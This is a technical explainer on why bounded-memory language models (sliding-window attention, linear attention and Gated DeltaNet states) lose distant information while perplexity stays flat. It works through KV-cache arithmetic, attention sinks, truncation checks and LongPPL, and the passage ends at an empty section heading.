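# Why sliding-window attention and fixed-size recurrent states lose distant information while perplexity stays flat

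## What windows and recurrent states keep, and what perplexity measures

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, given the tokens before it. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network at each position in real text to raise the probability of the token that came next. To generate text, software picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

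Most large language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let the calculation at each token draw on earlier tokens. In the standard design it can draw on all of them, so the memory needed grows with the text. Engineers have therefore built models with bounded memory, which keep either the last few thousand tokens or a fixed-size numerical summary of everything so far. These models can predict the next token about as well deep into a long document as near its start, yet still fail when a user asks for a fact from an early page. Both can be true because of what each design stores and what perplexity, the usual measure of prediction, averages over.

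### Full attention and the sliding window

At each layer, a token has a vector, a list of numbers that represents it in its context. The layer multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain that the query represents the current token when the layer compares it with earlier ones, and the key represents an earlier token in that comparison. The value is what the earlier token contributes to the result. They illustrate why earlier tokens matter with the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb has to agree with "keys", several words back, rather than the nearer "cabinet".

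The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. A large dot product means a good match. The layer divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the key vector, and passes the scores through a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their total so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. The output for token t is the weighted sum of the values:

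o_t = Σ_(i=1..t) a_(t,i) v_i, where a_(t,i) = exp(q_t·k_i / √d) / Σ_(j=1..t) exp(q_t·k_j / √d)

This is full attention, in the scaled dot-product form that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) described. A layer runs several copies, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

The exponential makes full attention good at picking out one item. Suppose 100,000 earlier tokens all get the same scaled score except one, which scores 15 higher. Since exp(15) is about 3.3 million, that token gets 97% of the weight, however far back it is.

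Sliding-window attention keeps the formula and shortens the sum. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, write the two side by side, and only the range of the index differs:

o_t = Σ_(i=t−W+1..t) a_(t,i) v_i

W is the window size, and the sum inside the softmax runs over the same W tokens. (When t is smaller than W, both sums begin at token 1.) With W = 4,096, a token 5,000 places back has weight zero whatever the query. Information from it can still arrive indirectly, through a token inside the window that picked it up from its own window one layer below. Many practical versions also keep the first few tokens permanently as attention sinks. *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) keeps four.

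### What the KV cache costs

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as a transformer generates text, so the software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. It does not store queries, because each query is used only at its own step.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the cache size for one token in one layer as 2 × (key-value heads) × (head dimension) × (bytes per number), where the 2 counts the key and the value. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. With 2-byte numbers, each token adds 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per layer, or 128 KiB across all 32 layers. A text of 131,072 tokens therefore needs 16 GiB, about as much as the model's 8 billion parameters at the same precision. One copy of the parameters can serve many users at once, but each active text needs its own cache.

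If all 32 layers use a 4,096-token window instead, each stored token still takes 128 KiB, but the cache stops growing at 4,096 tokens, or 512 MiB. That is 1/32 of the full-attention cache at 131,072 tokens. The saving depends on the software. Raschka points out that a program can apply the window when it computes attention and still hold the whole history in memory, which saves computation but little storage. Raschka also warns against assuming that a window can be added to any existing model without consequence, because evicting old entries changes the output of a model trained with full attention.

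### The recurrent state

A recurrent layer keeps one fixed-size array, the recurrent state, and updates it at every token. It does not store a list of past tokens.

The version that matters here grew out of attention itself. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential of the query-key product with a plain dot product between transformed queries and keys. With the exponential gone, the query factors out of the sum over the past. What remains in the sum depends only on keys and values, so the layer can keep a running total and discard the individual tokens. This is linear attention. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, write its bare form, without the transformation and the normalising denominator, as

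S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T, read with o_t = S_t q_t

The term v_t k_t^T is an outer product, a table in which each entry multiplies one number from the value by one number from the key. Adding it to S writes the association "this key goes with this value". Multiplying S by a query reads the state. Written out in full, the reading is

o_t = Σ_(i=1..t) v_i (k_i·q_t)

which has the same shape as full attention, except that raw dot products stand where the softmax weights were.

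Associations stored in the same recurrent state can interfere with each other. Suppose the state holds two associations, k_1 with v_1 and k_2 with v_2, where both keys have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6. A query equal to k_1 should return v_1, but it returns v_1 + 0.6 v_2. The second term would vanish if the keys were perpendicular, but a 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 mutually perpendicular directions, and texts usually have many more tokens than that. Full attention has the same overlapping keys but stores them separately, so the softmax can push the weight on v_2 close to zero.

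Later designs change how the layer updates the state. Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced, shrinks the whole state by a factor α_t between 0 and 1 before each new association goes in:

S_t = α_t S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T

The layer computes α_t from the current input, so the decay rate varies along the text. If α_t stayed at 0.99, an association would retain 37% of its strength after 100 tokens. Everything in the state decays at the same rate, and Yang and colleagues object that the layer therefore cannot clear out one stale association without weakening all the others.

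Their own design, Gated DeltaNet, keeps the decay and also removes whatever the state currently returns for the new key before it writes the new value:

S_t = α_t S_(t-1) (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T

Here I is the identity matrix and β_t, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the layer erases and writes. Suppose a text gives a meeting time as three o'clock and later moves it to five, and the layer produces the same unit-length key both times. Under plain linear attention, a query with that key returns the sum of the two values. Under Gated DeltaNet with β_t = 1, it returns only the new value. The erasure does not affect associations whose keys are perpendicular to this one, though the general decay still weakens them. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) separates erasing from writing, which the formula above controls with a single β_t.

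Heads of the same model also differ in how long their states retain information. *DeltaS* (2026) examined the states of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B as it processed streaming video. Some heads kept earlier contributions to the state for only a few seconds, while others still kept more than half of a contribution after a minute.

### Comparing the memory

The state of one head with 128-dimensional keys and values is a 128 × 128 matrix, 16,384 numbers. One token's key and value together take 256 numbers. So the matrix occupies the same space as 64 cached tokens, whether it summarises a paragraph or a library. If every one of the 8 heads in the 32 layers of the worked example kept such a matrix in place of its cache, the three designs would compare as follows:

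| Design, in all 32 layers | 4,096 tokens | 131,072 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 512 MiB | 16 GiB | 128 GiB |
| 4,096-token window | 512 MiB | 512 MiB | 512 MiB |
| Recurrent state | 8 MiB | 8 MiB | 8 MiB |

Real recurrent models often have larger states than this, but they are still much smaller than a transformer's cache. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) lists 26.00 MB of state for Mamba-2 and 20.05 MB for Gated DeltaNet, about a thousandth of the 25.77 GB cache for a transformer at 128K tokens.

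Many recent models are hybrids that mix different kinds of layers. According to *PrefixChain* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one full-attention layer, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, a close relative of Gated DeltaNet with finer-grained decay. Google's Gemma 3 instead uses five sliding-window layers for every full-attention layer.

A hybrid with full-attention layers is not a bounded-memory model. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has the same three-to-one pattern, the recurrent states take a constant 48 MiB according to *DeltaS*, while the caches of the full-attention layers grow by 32 KiB per token. The two are equal at 1,536 tokens. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) describes this crossover in general, with the states taking more memory below it and the cache taking more above it. At 131,072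 tokens the cache of Qwen3.5-9B reaches 4 GiB, but it lets the full-attention layers look up any earlier token directly. To judge whether a model with a recurrent state can retrieve distant facts, one therefore needs to know whether it also has full-attention layers.

### Perplexity

To measure how well a model predicts a text, one runs it over the text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

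perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ_(t=1..n) ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t-1)) )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39, which average 1.386. The perplexity is exp(1.386) = 4, meaning that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every token probability 1 would score 1. Because the average is taken per token, comparisons between models are safest when both divide text into tokens the same way.

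The formula uses only the probability of each token, regardless of where in the preceding text the useful evidence lay. A word given probability 1/4 contributes the same amount to perplexity whether the model relied on a sentence 50,000 tokens earlier or on the two words just before.

Researchers often plot perplexity against input length, including inputs longer than any in training. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, defined extrapolation as a model's ability to keep performing well on those longer inputs. Their method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens. They trained a model with ALiBi on 512-token sequences and tested it on Wikipedia articles, giving each prediction the longest context that the test length allowed. The model extrapolated by their definition, since its perplexity rose only from 17.98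 with 512 tokens of context to 18.3 with 3,072. A comparison model with the older sinusoidal position encoding did not extrapolate, and its perplexity rose from 18.35 to 360.12.

But the ALiBi model had six times as much text available at 3,072 tokens as at 512, and its predictions got no better. Press and colleagues inferred that it "might not be using contexts longer than the ones it was trained on". The extra text probably could have helped, since an ALiBi model trained on 3,072-token sequences reached a perplexity of 16.96 at that length, although longer training sequences may also have helped it in other ways.

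A model achieves length extrapolation if its predictions do not worsen as the text grows, and it uses distant text if changing that text would change its predictions. A flat perplexity curve is evidence only of length extrapolation. For example, in a model with a single layer of sliding-window attention and W = 4,096, the prediction depends on only the last 4,096 tokens, whether at token 5,000 or token 100,000. If the document is about equally hard to predict throughout, the curve will be flat, but replacing the first 90,000 tokens with another book would not change the prediction at token 100,000.

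## Reading a flat perplexity curve

Perplexity rises if software simply deletes the older part of the KV cache of a transformer trained with full attention. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this on several open models in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. Perplexity was normal until the text outgrew the cache, then jumped, in one case to nearly a thousand times its usual value. They found the cause and a simple fix, which they called StreamingLLM. With it, the same models kept perplexity level for millions of tokens, but they could not answer questions about anything that had left the cache.

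### Attention sinks

The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. In trained transformers, much of the weight that relevant tokens don't need goes to the first few tokens, which are called attention sinks. Xiao and colleagues measured attention from the 4,096th token in Meta's Llama-2-7B, averaging over 256 texts. The first token alone often received more than half of that attention, except in the lowest two layers. They suggest that the first tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them.

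Suppose a head gives 60% of its weight to a sink and 40% to the rest of the window. Evicting the sink removes 60% of the softmax denominator, so every remaining weight becomes 2.5 times as large even though the remaining scores haven't changed. A head that was adding a weak mix of recent tokens now adds a much stronger one. This happens in most layers at once, and the later layers receive inputs unlike those in training.

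On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with only the last 1,024 tokens in its cache, and 5.40 with the first 4 tokens plus the last 1,020. When Xiao and colleagues replaced those first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered far more than their content. Removing the first tokens had less effect on other models. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, Falcon-7B had a perplexity of 12.12 with the first four tokens and 17.90 without them.

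Sinks seem to follow from the softmax itself. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves this for one simple task, in which a model must combine the context at a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. A softmax model needs a sink to solve this task, but a model with ReLU attention does not, because its weights need not sum to 1. Developers can also build the sink in. According to MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, OpenAI's gpt-oss models learn one number b per head and add exp(b) to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than 1.

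### How StreamingLLM flattens the curve

StreamingLLM keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens permanently and fills the rest of the cache with the most recent tokens. It needs no retraining.

StreamingLLM also numbers tokens by their position in the cache rather than in the text. Most of these models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that their dot product reflects the distance between them. With positions taken from the text, the sinks would be a million positions away at token 1,000,000, a distance that never occurred in training. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and the model is processing token 9, StreamingLLM numbers these eight tokens 0 to 7. To do this, it stores each key unrotated and applies the rotation at every step. No distance exceeds the size of the cache, and the calculation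 has the same form at token 4,000,000 as at token 2,048.

Xiao and colleagues ran models from the Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia families over more than 4 million tokens, and perplexity stayed stable. The Llama-2 models had a cache of 2,048 tokens, about 0.05% of the text by the end. The text was 100 books joined end to end, so most of what came before a given page belonged to other books and would have helped little in predicting that page, even for a model with perfect memory.

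The same work includes a more telling comparison, between StreamingLLM and a slower method that discards all stored keys and values before each prediction and recomputes them from only the most recent tokens. Nothing earlier can influence the slower method's predictions. On texts of 20,000 tokens, StreamingLLM had nearly the same perplexity and ran up to 22 times faster. So it predicted about as well as a model that had never seen the earlier text.

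Perplexity also depended little on cache size. For Llama-2-7B, it was 9.73 with 512 tokens, 9.32 with 1,024, 9.08 with 2,048 and 9.59 with 4,096. Going from 512 to 4,096 tokens lowered it by only 1.4%, and the 4,096-token cache did worse than the 2,048-token one. For MPT-7B, perplexity rose with every increase in cache size, from 14.12 with 256 tokens to 14.99 with 2,048. Xiao and colleagues took this as a sign that the models may not make full use of the text they have. A perplexity of about 9.6 therefore barely indicates whether Llama-2-7B had 512 tokens available or 4,096.

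### When the answer leaves the cache

To test question answering, Xiao and colleagues built StreamEval, which feeds a model lines of information and asks a question after every ten lines. With StreamingLLM, models kept reasonable accuracy as the input approached 120,000 tokens. But the answer to every question was exactly 20 lines back, or about 460 tokens, however long the input was.

An appendix varies that distance. It uses a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to texts of 32,000 tokens, with caches of four sizes, each including the four sinks. The accuracies, in percent, include these:

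| Tokens between answer and question | Cache of 2,048 | Cache of 4,096 | Cache of 8,192 | Cache of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 85.80 | 84.60 | 81.15 | 77.65 |
| 1,840 | 75.30 | 77.15 | 76.40 | 73.80 |
| 2,300 | 0.00 | 61.60 | 50.10 | 40.50 |
| 4,600 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 62.75 | 46.90 |
| 9,200 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 45.70 |
| 18,400 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Accuracy was zero at every distance longer than the cache. In principle, tokens still in the cache could have carried the answer forward from their own windows, but in this test they carried too little of it to be useful. Larger caches extended the reach, but accuracy at 460 tokens fell from 85.80% with the smallest cache to 77.65% with the largest.

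The limit is just as sharp in Mistral 7B v0.1, which has a 4,096-token window by design. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) locates Mistral's retrieval limit between 4,089 and 4,098 tokens. The limit therefore arises not only because this model had learned to use full attention and never needed to pass information along.

Xiao and colleagues write that StreamingLLM does not extend the context window or improve long-term memory, and that it is unsuitable for summarising long documents or answering questions about them. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories, it scored 11.6 with a cache of the first 4 and most recent 3,496 tokens. With a cache of the same size holding the first 1,750 and most recent 1,750 tokens, it scored 18.2, about the same as cutting the middle out of the input (18.7). They attribute the lower score to losing important material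 at the start of the prompt.

### Why the loss barely affects perplexity

Most tokens are predictable from the words just before them. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much preceding text a model needed to predict the next token in passages from government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. For 75–80% of the predictions, the last 96 tokens were enough. They counted only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently, so the share among all tokens may differ.

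The few tokens that need distant text have little effect on the average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand repeats a fact from far back. A model that can read the fact gives that token a probability of 0.9, while a model that cannot gives it 0.001. The second model's loss on that token is higher by ln(900), or about 6.8. Averaged over a thousand tokens, the difference is 0.0068 per token, which raises a perplexity of 9.08 to 9.14. The second model would get every question about such facts wrong, but its perplexity curve would have the same shape and be less than 1% higher.

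The mismatch also occurs with full attention. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested Llama-2-7B on long arithmetic problems using position interpolation, which squeezes the position numbers of a long text into the range the model saw in training. At 8,192 tokens, twice the training length, interpolation cut perplexity from over 100 to 4.39, but most answers were still not exactly right. At 16,384 tokens, perplexity on the answer digits was about 16, worse than the 10 that guessing evenly among the ten digits would give.

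### ALiBi and the early-token effect

The ALiBi model described earlier had a flat curve too, and it has no window. Its attention score for a token at distance t − i is

q_t·k_i / √d − m (t − i)

where the slope m is fixed for each head before training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. Under the steepest slope, a token 100 places back loses 50 from its score, and since the softmax exponentiates scores, its weight all but vanishes. Under the gentlest, a token 512 places back loses 2, which multiplies its term in the softmax by 0.14. At 3,072 places the loss is 12 and the factor is 0.000006. A very high dot product could still overcome that, but in practice the penalty acts like a window with a soft edge.

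Whether ALiBi's perplexity improves with longer inputs depends on how one measures it. The quick method cuts the text into separate segments and starts each with an empty context, so predictions near the start of a segment have little preceding text to use. About 20% of predictions in 512-token segments have 100 or fewer tokens before them, compared with about 3% in 3,072-token segments. With this method, the perplexity of the ALiBi model that Press and colleagues trained on 512-token sequences fell from 19.73 to 18.40 as the segments grew to 3,072 tokens, so the model appears to make good use of the extra text.

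The improvement seen under the quick method disappeared under a slower one that gives every prediction the longest possible context, leaving a flat curve. The researchers concluded that most of the improvement came from having fewer predictions with little preceding text. A falling curve can therefore also mislead, unless every prediction has its full context.

Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, measured how far back the influence on a prediction extends. For each input token n they computed the gradient g_n, which describes how strongly a small change to that token's vector would change the next-token prediction. They divided its length by the total over all tokens:

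s_n = ‖g_n‖ / Σ_j ‖g_j‖

Adding up these shares from the most recent token backwards, they took the effective range to be the number of tokens needed to pass 99%. They applied this to 12-layer models with different windows, all trained on 512-token sequences, and compared the result with perplexity on scientific papers:

| Window | Effective range | Perplexity at 512 tokens | Perplexity at 8,192 tokens |
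|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | under 512 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| 80 | under 512 | 7.28 | 7.29 |
| 100 | under 512 | 7.04 | 7.02 |
| 120 | 768 | 6.77 | 8.90 |
| 160 | 1,024 | 6.41 | 67.5 |
| 320 | 1,536 | 6.04 | 202 |

The curve stayed flat when the effective range fitted inside the training length. The model with a 40-token window had a perfectly flat curve but the worst predictions at 512 tokens. Chi and colleagues also flattened the curve of the 160-token model by training it on 1,024-token sequences, after which its perplexity was 6.2 at every length from 2,048 to 8,192. A flat curve in these models means that training prepared them for everything they encounter in longer inputs, which is easiest to achieve with a short range.

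With standard ALiBi, perplexity on the same kind of text rose from 5.25 at 512 tokens to 5.58 at 2,048 and then stayed there up to 8,192. The gradients showed some influence from as far as 2,048 tokens back. Text beyond the training length therefore did affect the predictions, but it made them slightly worse, which qualifies the suggestion by Press and colleagues that ALiBi might not use such text.

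### The truncation check

Removing distant text from a model's input can show whether the model benefits from it. Chi and colleagues tested this with ALiBi and with their own position method, Sandwich. Sandwich's penalty grows quickly with distance at first and then levels off, so distant tokens keep some weight. On 4,096-token inputs, they limited the cache to the last 2,048 tokens. ALiBi's perplexity barely changed, from 5.58 to 5.59, but Sandwich's rose from 5.15 to 5.31, so Sandwich had been getting some benefit from the older half of the text.

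For a model with an unknown effective range, the check goes as follows:

1. Plot perplexity against position in long, continuous documents, giving each prediction all the text before it. If the curve rises steeply past some length, the model has failed to extrapolate, and one should fix that first.
2. If the curve is flat or falling, choose a stretch of tokens deep in each document and record the model's perplexity on it.
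3. Score the same tokens again with only the last 2,000 to 4,000 tokens before each one. Run the model afresh on the shortened text, with its usual start-of-text token. Deleting old cache entries is a weaker test, because the entries that remain may already contain information from the deleted ones. A recurrent model, whose curve can be just as flat, should start from an empty state.
4. Compare the two perplexities. If the second is higher, the model was benefiting from the older text. If it is lower, the older text was doing harm, as happened with Sandwich on 8,192-token web pages, where the shorter cache improved perplexity from 24.7 to 24.1.

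Both measurements should use the same trained model and the same tokens. Sandwich's perplexity varied by about 0.4 between training runs, more than twice the effect of truncation at 4,096 tokens.

If truncating the context doesn't change perplexity, the documents may contain little useful distant information. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that on ordinary web text, the loss of full-attention models kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens. On poetry, the loss seemed to level off. Truncating the context of a good full-attention model on the same documents shows whether they contain useful distant information. If truncation raises that model's perplexity but not the bounded-memory model's, the bounded memory is probably at fault.

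Another test scrambles the older text instead of removing it. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) did this with an older type of recurrent network. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) used both removal and scrambling to test two models on books. The first model had 256-token windows that could in theory relay information from about 5,000 tokens back, but its perplexity stopped improving after about 1,000 tokens of context. The second, the Routing Transformer, could also attend to distant tokens with similar content, and its perplexity levelled off after about 2,000. Shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 of the most distant tokens made no notable difference to its overall perplexity. Yet on words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, its predictions kept improving up to 8,000 tokens of context. A truncation test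 that averages over every token can therefore show no change even when the model uses distant text.

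## Measuring the tokens that depend on distant text

Perplexity is computed from the average loss over all tokens, so it barely changes when a model fails only on the few that need a distant fact. If the loss on a fraction f of the tokens rises by Δ nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), perplexity is multiplied by exp(fΔ). Take the earlier example, in which one token in a thousand needs a distant fact. Suppose a model that can retrieve the fact has a loss of 0.1 nats on that token, a model that cannot has a loss of 8, and both have a loss of 2 on every other token. Their perplexities are 7.38 and 7.43, which differ by a factor of exp(0.001 × 7.9), or about 1.008.

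The two perplexities would match if the second model's loss on the ordinary tokens were slightly lower, at 1.992 nats instead of 2. Someone choosing between the models by perplexity would then have no reason to prefer the one that can retrieve facts.

Measured only on tokens that depend on distant facts, the perplexities would be 1.1 and 2,981. Such tokens are hard to find in ordinary text because nobody has labelled them.

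### Perplexity against long-text tasks

Real models show the same mismatch. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested three models with context windows of 100,000 tokens or more. They compared each model's loss on 50 books, in chunks of 76,000 tokens, with its performance on summarising meetings, answering questions about stories and retrieving names. In the retrieval task, the model read 3,200 lines, each naming a person and that person's cat, then had to name one person's cat.

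They also measured Llama-2-7B on the same books, giving it only the previous 4,000 tokens for each prediction. The figures they label "PPL" are average losses in nats, and the table below converts them to perplexities. The summary and question scores measure overlap with reference answers, so higher is better.

| Model | Perplexity on books | Meeting summaries | Story questions | Names retrieved |
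|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN-7B-128K | 6.54 | 19.79 | 16.84 | 6.5% |
| LongLoRA-7B-100K | 7.40 | 21.53 | 18.38 | 48.5% |
| Yi-6B-200K | 7.92 | 20.48 | 14.49 | 38% |
| Llama-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | 6.92 | – | – | – |

YaRN had the best perplexity and by far the worst retrieval. Llama-2 predicted the books better than two of the three long-context models, although its context never held more than about a twentieth of a chunk.

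The comparison slightly favours Llama-2, which almost always had its full 4,000 tokens of context, while the other models started each chunk with no preceding text. But only about 5% of a chunk's tokens are among its first 4,000. To explain LongLoRA's deficit, the missing context would have to raise the loss on each of those tokens by about 1.3 nats, which seems far too much. Three models are too few to support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that perplexity and long-text ability are uncorrelated. But the Llama-2 result does show that a model can have a competitive perplexity on books without any access to distant text.

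Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result in *Giraffe*, where they extended the original LLaMA-13B beyond its training length with several position methods. Every method lost accuracy on tasks at lengths where perplexity was still reasonable. For one test, they chose questions about Wikipedia articles with numerical answers and changed the number everywhere it occurred in the article, so that a model had to use the article rather than remember the answer from training.

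### Many tokens gain, but the average barely moves

In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran YaRN, LongLoRA and Yi on six books and compared each token's loss before and after doubling the available context. Doubling it from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens made 53–55% of tokens easier to predict, and doubling it from 32,000 to 64,000 still made 40–45% easier. These results seem hard to reconcile with Llama-2's good score.

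These percentages count any decrease in loss, however small, so a token whose probability rises from 0.500 to 0.505 counts as easier. Almost as many tokens became harder. In the last doubling of Yi's context, 39.8% of tokens became easier and 35.4% became harder, and the average loss fell from 2.024 to 2.015 nats. Extra text therefore changes most predictions, but the changes largely cancel out in the average.

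A model limited to 4,000 tokens of context therefore predicts only slightly worse on average. Extending the context from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered the loss of the three models by only 0.06 to 0.08 nats. A model that is slightly better at predicting from nearby text can make up that difference, which is how Llama-2 could match models with much longer contexts.

The added text improved predictions most for nouns and adjectives, especially for the first token of a word, since the rest is easier to guess once the word has begun. Predictions also improved more when the added text contained more copies of the five-token phrase that the predicted token completed, with a rank correlation between 0.31 and 0.53.

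With longer inputs, the models gave a higher probability to their top guess whether or not it was right. The researchers suspect that this growing confidence contributes to the fall in perplexity, so some of the improvement may not come from information in the distant text.

### Splitting perplexity by recall

Since repeated phrases benefit most from distant text, one can look for memory failures by measuring tokens that complete a repeated phrase separately from the rest. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Zoology* to compare attention with gated convolutions, a family of designs that need less computation. They trained models with 70 million to 360 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

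A convolution combines earlier tokens as

y_i = Σ_j k_j ⊙ u_(i−j)

where u_(i−j) is the vector of the token j places back, k_j is a learned vector and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. The weight k_j depends on how far back the token is and not on what it says. A gate then multiplies the result by another transformation of the input. One of the models, RWKV, is usually classed as a recurrent network, but Arora and colleagues show that it can also be written in this form.

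The study looked for associative recall, in which a model produces the value that followed a key earlier in the text. For example, if an article has mentioned Tim Rice, the model should predict "Rice" the next time it reaches "Tim". The study counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same text but at most 1,250 times in the training data. The second condition excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can complete without looking back. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of all tokens.

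The largest models in the main comparison, all with 351 million to 360 million parameters, had these perplexities:

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens | Share of gap due to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 | – |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 | 65.8% |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 | 98.2% |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 | 100% |

To get the last column, they divided the extra loss on recall tokens by the extra loss on all tokens:

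share = (N_recall × ΔL_recall) / (N_all × ΔL_all)

Here N is a number of tokens and ΔL is the model's average loss minus that of attention. RWKV's average loss was about 0.66 nats higher than attention's on recall tokens, but only 0.04 nats higher over all tokens, because it did slightly better than attention on the rest. Across the gated convolutions, associative recall accounted for 82% of the perplexity gap on average.

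Making the models larger did not remove the problem. A 1.4-billion-parameter Hyena model had a perplexity of 3.43 on recall tokens, worse than the 2.41 of a 70-million-parameter attention model. Arora and colleagues had more success with a targeted change to a simple gated convolution. In fewer than 10% of its layers, they added an operation that acted only where a token pair repeated. One version was attention restricted to those positions. With this addition, the model outperformed the transformer on the Pile, which is good evidence that recall was what the convolutions lacked.

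The rule counts repeats at any distance. A model can do well on nearby repeats and still miss every distant one, so a test of a sliding-window model should include only tokens whose pair last appeared outside the window. The rule also misses facts that are repeated in different words, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge.

### LongPPL

A more general method is to measure directly which tokens need distant text. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) begins with LongEval, a test that lists many labelled lines, each with a number, and asks for one of the numbers. Most of the expected answer repeats the wording of the question, and the model only has to search the text for the number. Across prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the number followed the model's accuracy closely, while perplexity on the rest of the answer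 was almost unrelated to it.

To find comparable tokens in ordinary documents, they use a second, capable model as a reference. It scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only about the last K tokens. They compute two quantities from its probabilities:

LSD(x_i) = ln P_ref(x_i | all earlier tokens) − ln P_ref(x_i | last K tokens)

LCL(x_i) = ln P_ref(x_i | all earlier tokens)

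The long-short difference (LSD) measures how much the distant text helps the reference model predict a token. The long-context likelihood (LCL) measures how well the model predicts the token from the full text. By default, K is 4,096 and the method selects a token if LSD > 2 and LCL > −2. This means the full text must make the token at least 7.4 times as likely as the short text does, and give it a probability of at least 13.5%.

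Suppose the distant text raises the probability of a surname from 0.02 to 0.6. Its LSD is 3.4 and its LCL is −0.5, so it qualifies. A token that goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a larger LSD, 4.6, but does not qualify because its LCL is −4.6. Such tokens are hard to predict with or without the distant text. On LongEval, LSD alone separated answer tokens from the others with 85.6% accuracy, and adding LCL raised this to 98.2%.

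LongPPL is the perplexity of the model under test on the set S of selected tokens, with all the preceding text available:

LongPPL = exp( −(1/|S|) Σ_(i in S) ln P_model(x_i | all earlier tokens) )

Fang and colleagues calculated perplexity on the tokens that depend on distant text for nine models, using 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens and Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the reference. They correlated the results with the models' scores on LongEval, LongBench (which covers tasks such as question answering and summarising) and RULER (synthetic long-text tasks). Lower perplexity is better, so a useful measure should have a correlation near −1.

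| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| All tokens, weighted by benefit from distant text | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Perplexity and LongPPL can rank two models in opposite orders. Yarn-7B had a lower perplexity than Qwen1.5-14B (4.20 against 5.30) but a higher LongPPL (3.67 against 2.90). Part of the weak correlation for ordinary perplexity may arise because the models divide text into tokens differently. Because of this difference, the researchers had to match the selected tokens across models for LongPPL.

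The thresholds made little difference. An LSD cut-off of α = 2 and an LCL cut-off of β = −1 gave correlations of −0.92, −0.94 and −0.96. The weakest correlation among the settings tested was −0.75, on RULER with α = 1 and β = −2. But all nine models are transformers, so these correlations do not show how well LongPPL ranks recurrent models.

For a sliding-window model, K should be at least as large as the window. If the window is 8,192 tokens and K is 4,096, some of the selected tokens will depend on text that is still inside the window. The truncation check described earlier is also more sensitive on the selected tokens. If the model under test predicts them equally well without the older text, it is not using that text where it would help most.

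### How few tokens qualify

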